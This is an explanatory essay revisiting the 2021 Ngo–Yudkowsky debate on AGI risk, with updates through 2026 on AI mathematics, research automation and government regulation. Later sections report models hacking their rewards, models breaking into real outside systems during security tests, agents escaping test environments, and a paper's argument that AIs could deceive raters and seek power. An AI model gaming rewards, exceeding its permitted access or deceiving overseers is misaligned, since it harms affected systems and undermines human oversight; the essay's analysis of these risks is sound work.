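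They then argued about expected utility theory, the more technical idea behind Yudkowsky's use of consequentialism. The theory describes an agent that gives each possible outcome a value and chooses the action with the highest total:

expected utility of an action = sum of (probability of each outcome × value of that outcome)

An agent that multiplies each outcome's value by its probability would choose a one-in-ten chance of something worth 50, which scores 5, over a certain 4. Yudkowsky argued that an agent whose choices don't fit some scheme like this will waste resources. Ngo asked what successful new predictions the theory had made. People easily find theories that fit what they already know and then trust them too much, and testing predictions can catch this.

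Yudkowsky replied that the theory is too simple to produce many surprises. It predicts that people want some things more than others, consider some events more likely than others, and act on both. It also predicts that someone who wants money will look for a way around a regulation that stops them from making it. He compared this with evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people enjoy sex. Everybody already knew that, but he argued that it is still evidence for evolutionary psychology, because living things could have evolved to enjoy rolling down hills instead. He said there were only two major examples of general intelligence to learn from, natural selection and humans, and that people who refused to reason from them would end up relying on some other theory without admitting it.

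Ngo said that having only two examples made the lack of predictions more worrying. Yudkowsky asked what new prediction probability theory had ever made, and Ngo named most applications of the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent measurements usually follows a bell curve. Yudkowsky answered that he could then count every algorithm that uses expected utility. Ngo found such examples better than nothing but still fairly unsatisfying.

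After the chat's publication, Wentworth offered a prediction about bacteria. A bacterium can often turn chemical A into B and B back into A, but doing both at once wastes energy, so it should suppress one of the two reactions. More generally, biologists should be able to give each chemical a value such that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. If they found an exception, they should also find some useful purpose behind it, and Wentworth said that failing to find one would count heavily against the theory. Ngo welcomed this as a very useful example. Another commenter pointed to the Bellman equation, which is fundamental to reinforcement learning:

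value of a situation = immediate reward + value of the best situation reachable next

DeepMind had used a method based on this equation to train an AI to play Atari games. Ngo said he would have to think much longer about how far such successes supported Yudkowsky's conclusions.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Ngo was treating expected utility like Newton's theory of gravity, when it was more like calculus. We don't judge calculus by whether it leads to the discovery of a planet, he argued, and the right question is whether a particular thing in the world behaves as the mathematics describes. Ngo answered that he first needed to know whether the idea was clear enough outside artificial examples to predict anything. Fluid dynamics, he noted, isn't a theory of the economy just because money flows. He wanted predictions because they would help him tell a precise idea from a suggestive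 metaphor.

Ngo's request seems reasonable for people who can't check Yudkowsky's intuitions. But the examples from bacteria and Atari would not settle the dispute about alignment, since a bacterium can use energy efficiently without planning. Yudkowsky made one prediction that is more relevant. He said that if developers train a large network until it solves many unfamiliar problems, it will tend to weigh outcomes and their likelihood and divide its resources accordingly. Testing this would require examining how the network makes choices, as well as how many problems it solves.

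### The Riemann hypothesis and its limits as a test

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He had discovered it while working with Claude and published it without an ordinary paper (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several proof checkers had accepted it.

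Ngo's forecast about theorem-proving succeeded strikingly with the proof, but this isn't evidence for his view over that of Yudkowsky, who had said in 2021 that it might happen. In the later conversation, Ngo predicted that AIs could do mathematics "shallowly", as they had learned to play Go, and Yudkowsky agreed that mathematics was probably shallower than science.

The proof is also weak evidence about whether progress is gradual. According to Anthropic, staff had asked Claude to try to prove the hypothesis earlier in 2026, and it failed but found a new result on a related problem. At the time, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said that neither people nor AI had made progress on the hypothesis itself. The proof came about three months later, but a proof is either complete or not, so steady improvement in reasoning can still produce a sudden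 success, as in the example of the 1,000-step argument.

Claude, which helped find it, is a general-purpose language model that people also use for writing, programming and office work, whereas a chess program can only play chess. Claude doesn't look much like the narrow successes Ngo began with. It fits his spectrum well, because it started out predicting text and went on to do original mathematics. But it is less reassuring than another AlphaGo would have been, because it also knows a great deal about people.

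Claude didn't do all the work alone. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Quanta magazine contrasted Alpöge's months of expert guidance with the 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. It is also unclear how deeply Claude thought. In 2021, Yudkowsky could imagine, but did not expect, a skilful scientist that had ten thousand shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour. Alpöge's written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, so mathematicians will need time to work out which kind of thinking went into it. The Lean and Mathlib communities refer to the proof's "new ideas", which suggests that Claude and Alpöge did more than rearrange old ones.

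The proof alarmed Yudkowsky. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as calling the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He argued that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can reliably test, including the work of improving AI. He compared the proof to a company producing a million tons of uranium that wasn't yet weapons-grade. This is consistent with his comment in 2021, when he accepted that the proof might come before a catastrophe but never said it would be a sign of safety. But he now seems to put more weight on how widely the methods could apply, and less on the difference between proving theorems and designing machines.

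Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, had recently tested an ability close to the one that worried him. In October, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) described an experiment in which AIs tried to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had just published and the AIs had never seen. In the human method, an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The AIs ran experiments costing thousands of dollars in computing time, and the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. That fits Ngo's view that AI can be much better at one kind of intellectual work than at another. However, the result comes from an early version of the test, with only one human method for comparison, and it may soon be out of date. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported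 that the abilities needed for AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

Ngo's third case is harder to check because developers now train models like Claude to use tools and carry out tasks, so they are no longer AIs trained only to answer questions. Claude can act as well as answer questions, since its sub-agents did their mathematics by creating and editing files. But nobody can tell from such behaviour how much of the ability to act would have appeared without that training. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard the group expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. This is some sign of the gap Ngo expected between knowing and doing. But those models had far more training in practical tasks than the AI in his example, so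 the difficulty may instead lie in reliability or in knowledge of a particular workplace.

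## Would there be time, and would governments use it?

Ngo's plan needed time as well as the right kind of AI. If developers went from GPT-3 to an AI capable of taking over the world in only a few months, nobody could do much with the systems in between, and governments would hardly have begun to react. In the second half of the write-up, Ngo explains why he expects the most dangerous kind of training to come late, then estimates how much governments would do in the meantime.

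### Three ways to train an AGI

The write-up's three training methods differ in where the feedback comes from. In self-supervised training, an AI learns from text, code or video by predicting some parts of the data from others, such as the next word on a web page, so nobody has to supply the answers. In task-based RL, people would probably judge how well the AI did each bounded task. In open-ended RL, an AI might run a simulated company for ten years and be scored on the company's final value.

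Ngo worried most about open-ended reinforcement learning, which fits his argument in the debate that an AI's drives depend on what its training rewards. Training an AI to fix bugs gives it little reason to develop long-term goals, whereas training it to run a company rewards it for keeping a goal and gathering whatever helps achieve it.

He also thought open-ended RL was a long way off. Feedback from the real world is slow, and an AI that has to wait ten years to find out whether a plan worked gets very little feedback to learn from. A simulation can run faster, but Ngo expected developers to have trouble making one rich enough.

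Yudkowsky agreed that there were "years, plural" to go, but noted that people tend to say this right up until the event. He didn't think environments would delay developers for long. Posing a hard problem usually takes less effort than solving it, just as multiplying two large primes is easier than factoring the product. So he expected developers to find it easier to make a simulation more challenging than to make an AI smart enough for it.

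Ngo was right about the order. Since 2024, the leading laboratories have taken language models that learned from text and trained them further by RL, largely on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. The evidence on environments is mixed. In *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026), an essay about how alignment researchers sped up AI, Ngo recalls that a team at DeepMind worked on Gaia, a huge virtual world where agents were to learn intelligence by hunting and eating each other. He doesn't think anything came of it. But developers didn't need such a world, because an ordinary computer full of software is a fairly rich environment and is easy to copy.

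Ngo's point about slow feedback has held up better. A commenter on his *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment* (2026) quotes a criticism of the best-known graph of AI progress, which comes from the testing group METR. According to the criticism, the graph covers fairly cleanly specified tasks in software, security and machine learning, and AI is so good at these partly because feedback on them is plentiful.

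The tasks have also grown longer, and agents now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. This matters because Yudkowsky had commented that any safety in task-based RL came from the limits on the tasks, not from the human feedback. As those limits loosen, task-based RL becomes more like the open-ended kind. Even short tasks can teach an AI to cheat. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* (2026), a reply to Ngo's retrospective, mentions that OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet hacked their rewards, meaning they got high scores without doing what the developers wanted.

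Ngo had hoped that iterated amplification would make task-based RL more powerful, and so make catastrophe less likely. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had proposed this method, which combines many AIs that each imitate a person, in theory making a system that is more capable and still safe. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone would get it to work in time. By 2026, Ngo broadly agreed with Yudkowsky's criticism that the method hides the hard part of the problem in how the AIs interact. The laboratories adopted RL from human feedback, which Christiano and others had justified as a first step, but Ngo says the next step more or less never came.

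### Useful but not yet dangerous

In the third chat, Ngo asked Yudkowsky to name the most impressive technology that companies would sell before AGI killed everyone. Yudkowsky said this was very hard to predict, and that in 2014 he hadn't foreseen a program mastering Go two years later. He suggested online anime companions with impressively humanlike conversation. He also said he expected AGI to kill everyone before companies commercialised self-driving cars, and GDP to stay on its previous trend until AGI did so.

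Yudkowsky expected a sudden change partly because of regulation. Builders already know how to manufacture cheap homes, he said, and scientists can design a vaccine in a day, but regulation keeps people from getting the benefit. An AI that was better at these things would meet the same obstacles, while regulation wouldn't stop nanomachines that eat the biosphere. He could even imagine language models cutting GDP by 5% by automatically filing lawsuits and environmental objections. Ngo agreed that regulation was a huge problem but didn't think it was severe enough to have this effect. Shah, commenting a week later, found Yudkowsky's point fair and moved somewhat towards expecting fewer AI products before the dangerous systems arrived.

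Soares thought the disagreement was about a "half-capable" window between AIs that memorise shallow patterns and the laser-like planners he had described earlier. He understood Yudkowsky to be fairly confident that humanity wouldn't pass through this window slowly. Much of Ngo's hope depended on the window, because people could learn practical alignment at the start of it and perhaps save the world partway through. The disagreement also affected what each man expected of governments. In Soares's paraphrase, Ngo imagined them dealing with AGI after a century of progress in ten years, when everyone was much richer and there had been a couple of warning shots, while Yudkowsky imagined them dealing with it "the day after tomorrow".

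Yudkowsky replied that a slow passage wouldn't contradict his view, since AIs without deep generality might be able to raise GDP. But he thought that making two strawberries identical down to the cells, though not the molecules, lay beyond the window. This seemed to require inventing a branch of engineering without detailed simulations that took little compute to practise on. He expected that the first AI able to do it could also end the world.

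In November 2021, before the log came out, he added two comments. He said he had worded the forecast about cars incautiously, and would now say only that he wouldn't be at all surprised if it came true. He became firmer about the window, saying he would be very pleasantly surprised if people spent five years with AIs that could dramatically increase world GDP and were really being used to do so. He knew of no single principle that ruled this out, but several undramatic things would have to go differently than he expected.

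The original forecast about cars was wrong, since Waymo sells driverless rides in several American cities. The forecast about conversation was right but too modest, since the same models that chat also write software and prove theorems. The GDP forecast is harder to judge. *Pragmatism and Pessimization* cites a figure of 39% for AI investment's share of US real GDP growth in the first nine months of 2025. At 2% annual growth, that would be about 0.8 percentage points. But the figure measures what companies spend on AI and would be just as high if the AI turned out to be useless, so it doesn't show that AI has pushed the economy off its earlier trend.

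Yudkowsky's comment was about AIs that can dramatically raise world GDP. GPT-3 couldn't do that, so the fact that more than five years have passed since the chats doesn't refute him. If the five years began with the agents of 2025 or 2026, most of that time is still to come.

Ngo now says that events have vindicated Christiano, who argued in 2018 that takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, would be much slower than Yudkowsky had originally predicted. Ngo also doesn't expect a "software-only singularity", in which AIs improve their own software faster and faster without needing more chips, though several researchers he names, including Christiano, take that possibility seriously. The last five years look like the period Ngo hoped for, in which AIs are very useful and apparently can't take over. We can't infer from this how much longer the period will last, and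 by late 2026 the abilities needed for AI research were improving fast.

### How much would governments have to do?

Ngo ranked past efforts by competent power, looking mainly at the United States. He placed three possible measures for AI on the same scale, but called these placements "wild speculations" because he had only just thought of the framework.

| Past effort, from least to most | Details Ngo gave | AI measure he put at this level |
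|---|---|---|
| Bans on chemical and biological weapons | | The US and China keep every other country from becoming a leader in AI |
| COVID | mRNA vaccines, lockdowns, mask mandates | |
| Nuclear non-proliferation | | |
| International Space Station | About $75 billion from the US | |
| Climate change | More than $154 billion from the US, not very effectively spent | The US and China enforce a ban on AIs above a certain level of autonomy |
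| Project Apollo | $156 billion in 2019 dollars, 400,000 workers at its peak | The US and China launch a joint AGI project in good faith |
| First World War | | |
| Second World War | | |

A ban on autonomous AIs may look easy at this level. Ngo was imagining a world in which the forces that usually make technologies illegal were already working against autonomous AGI. On the joint project, he mentioned an article reporting that Kennedy had offered the Soviet Union a shared Moon mission and that Khrushchev had nearly accepted. This surprised Ngo, who had thought of the space race as a zero-sum contest for prestige.

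Yudkowsky thought Ngo had badly misjudged which of these steps would be harder. Two governments can set up a joint project by themselves, but keeping everyone else from leading in AI means forcing that on countries that don't want it. He thought this would take an effort closer to the First World War, with credible threats of military action against former allies. Chemical weapons were easier to ban, in his view, because people hated them and no large industry profited from the equipment for making them. AI is profitable, and a ban would have to close chip factories and computing centres in many countries while letting the United States and China go ahead. He compared this to banning advanced metal-forging so that nobody else could build better aeroplanes. He said that only an effort on the scale of the Second World War would start to gain significant time, and that governments wouldn't come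 near it.

Shulman agreed that restricting AI would be much harder than banning chemical weapons. Those weapons had little military use, which was central to getting countries to agree to the ban, and some countries still used them afterwards. He said the ban on biological weapons had failed completely. After agreeing to it, the Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons programme in history, and the United States couldn't tell for sure that it had.

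But Shulman also thought the comparison with metal-forging was too pessimistic. Metal-forging is cheap and exists all over the world, whereas the most advanced chips come from a single supply chain that relies on the Dutch company ASML, whose most advanced machines for printing circuits contain over 100,000 parts. Whoever controls that chain can control who builds AGI if it needs a great many of these chips, but the problem gets much worse if it needs only a few.

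This moved Yudkowsky somewhat. He now thought that governments might manage to lock up the supply of AI chips with an effort on the scale of the First World War rather than the Second, but he worried that other countries would copy the supply chain, even if their chips were a generation or two behind. When he asked what would happen if aliens seized ASML, Shulman guessed that the rest of the world would fail to rebuild the technology in two years but succeed in ten, which Yudkowsky found reasonable. On these estimates, controlling chips could gain several years but wouldn't be a permanent solution.

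The United States has since used this supply chain to limit China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment through export restrictions. Ngo's list doesn't include such restrictions, and all three of its measures involve the two countries working together.

### From COVID to a higher estimate of risk

Yudkowsky and Ngo had already drawn opposite lessons from COVID in the third chat. Yudkowsky described how the US Food and Drug Administration had stopped hospitals from using their own virus tests while the official tests were giving bad results. He concluded that if governments did anything, they would do exactly the wrong thing in some unpredictable way. His simplest guess was that they would do nothing in advance, as before the 2007 mortgage crisis. He thought the best cooperation anyone could hope for was on the level of the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, and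 he doubted that today's governments could set one up.

Ngo said one could also draw a different lesson, that governments will restrict new technologies at colossal expense when there is even a small risk of great harm. He asked who had predicted the lockdowns. Yudkowsky admitted that he hadn't, but called the lesson absurdly optimistic. If it were true, he said, governments would have agreed on a worldwide ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists sometimes make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Ngo answered that he wasn't predicting such a reaction, only showing that Yudkowsky was picking the pessimistic interpretations.

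In the write-up, Ngo forecast that governments and wider society would probably put as much competent effort into AI risk as they had into COVID. He thought an effort as large as the one on climate change was plausible but not likely. He expected the case for alignment to become much stronger as researchers found more compelling examples of misalignment, and suggested preparing to publicise them. He thought a key reason so many past predictions of doom had failed was that problems become easier to understand and solve as they get closer.

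Even so, Ngo decided, before Yudkowsky had commented on the document, that his three measures required too much competent power to justify the optimism about governance he had brought to the debate. On his own scale, an effort the size of the COVID response would be enough to keep other countries from leading in AI, but not for the ban on autonomous AIs or the joint project. If Yudkowsky was right that Ngo had far underestimated the power needed for the easiest measure, a COVID-sized effort wouldn't be enough for any of them.

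He had also found Yudkowsky's arguments about consequentialism less convincing than he expected, but his change of view on governance outweighed this, and overall he thought the risk from AI was higher than he had before the debate. He expected his views to stay unsettled while he thought more about particular measures.

### What governments did

The compelling examples have started to appear. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done. The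 tasks were bounded, so AIs can cause this sort of trouble without long-term ambitions. But the incidents don't show an AI seeking power for itself, which is what Ngo and Yudkowsky were most worried about.

Governments have responded, though on a small scale so far. In September 2026, leading AI companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the law firm Arnold & Porter describes in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

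The European Union has gone further. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, August 2026). In December, Reuters carried a report that the Commission planned to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI after both had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments. This matches Ngo's expectation that concrete examples of misalignment would lead governments to act.

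All of this is well short of the COVID response, which closed schools and businesses across much of the world. Yudkowsky's simplest guess was that governments would do nothing, and they have already done more than that. His more careful guess was about single governments. He thought it more likely than not that any given one would react no more effectively than governments had prepared for pandemics before 2020. The audit hasn't happened yet, so it can't settle whether the United States has done better than that. The United States and China haven't adopted any of Ngo's three measures.

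### Ngo's later views

About a year after the debate, Ngo set out the danger again with Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022). They assumed that developers would build AGI much as they were already building their best models, with self-supervised training on a lot of data followed by RL from human feedback on many tasks. An AI that understood its own situation could learn to deceive the people rating it, since that sometimes earns more reward. It could also acquire goals that carried over to new situations, and seek power to achieve them. They argued that an extension of existing methods could be enough to create this danger, whereas in the write-up Ngo had expected most of it to come from a kind of training that was still distant.

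Reviewers at one conference liked the paper, but the chair rejected it as too speculative. Ngo now thinks less of it for a different reason. He wrote in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* in February 2026 that its main goal had been to put alignment ideas into terms machine-learning researchers would accept, and that he and others had tried too hard to do this. He also finds "P(doom)", meaning the probability of catastrophe, and "AGI timelines" too vague or confused to help people think clearly, so it is hard to compare his present estimate of the risk with the one he gave in 2021. In his retrospective, he says that whether AI goes well or badly "seems up for grabs".

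Ngo has left OpenAI, and the podcast Manifold describes him as an independent researcher and philosopher. He still considers the alignment problem real and extremely important. When a commenter on *A retrospective of AI alignment* said that technical safety work had become surprisingly good, Ngo called the claim "pretty bizarre" after all the hacking incidents. He has changed his mind much more about what safety researchers should do than about whether the problem matters.

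In 2021 Ngo expected task-based RL to change the situation before open-ended RL arrived, and it did, but partly by starting a race. In *Pragmatism and Pessimization*, he argues that RL from human feedback, which safety researchers had developed, helped make ChatGPT easy to use, and that ChatGPT then drew many billions of dollars into AI. He points out that people preferred the answers of a small OpenAI model trained with this method to those of a model more than a hundred times larger trained without it. Christiano thinks the method mattered less, and that ordinary training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

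Ngo is also now wary of having AIs do alignment research, which he had proposed to Yudkowsky as a solution. He says that making models better at alignment research is extremely similar to making them better at AI research in general. He expects Anthropic's work on this to speed up recursive self-improvement much more than its supporters think.

His hopes for government have changed as well. In the write-up, he wanted to prepare examples that would make decision-makers take AI seriously. In a later post, *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, he still expects more people to become worried as AI advances, but warns that trying to control others tends to backfire. By 2026, he listed trying to convince the US government to take AGI much more seriously among the strategies likely to repeat past mistakes, as quoted in *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*. He also thinks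 that planning around a race between the United States and China makes racing look like the default and trust between them look naive.

The reply that quotes him disagrees on both points. It argues that alerting the government is one of the few ways to deal with companies that care less about safety, and that the Soviet Union and the United States signed a treaty in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Ngo has more sympathy than most alignment researchers for campaigns to pause AI, though he worries that the campaigners don't reliably distinguish policies that would concentrate power in a dictator's hands from those that wouldn't. Shulman objects that a voluntary pause now could use up the chance of one later, when it would matter more. Ngo is sceptical because he thinks people in the field have too often used guesses about later effects to justify what they already wanted to do.
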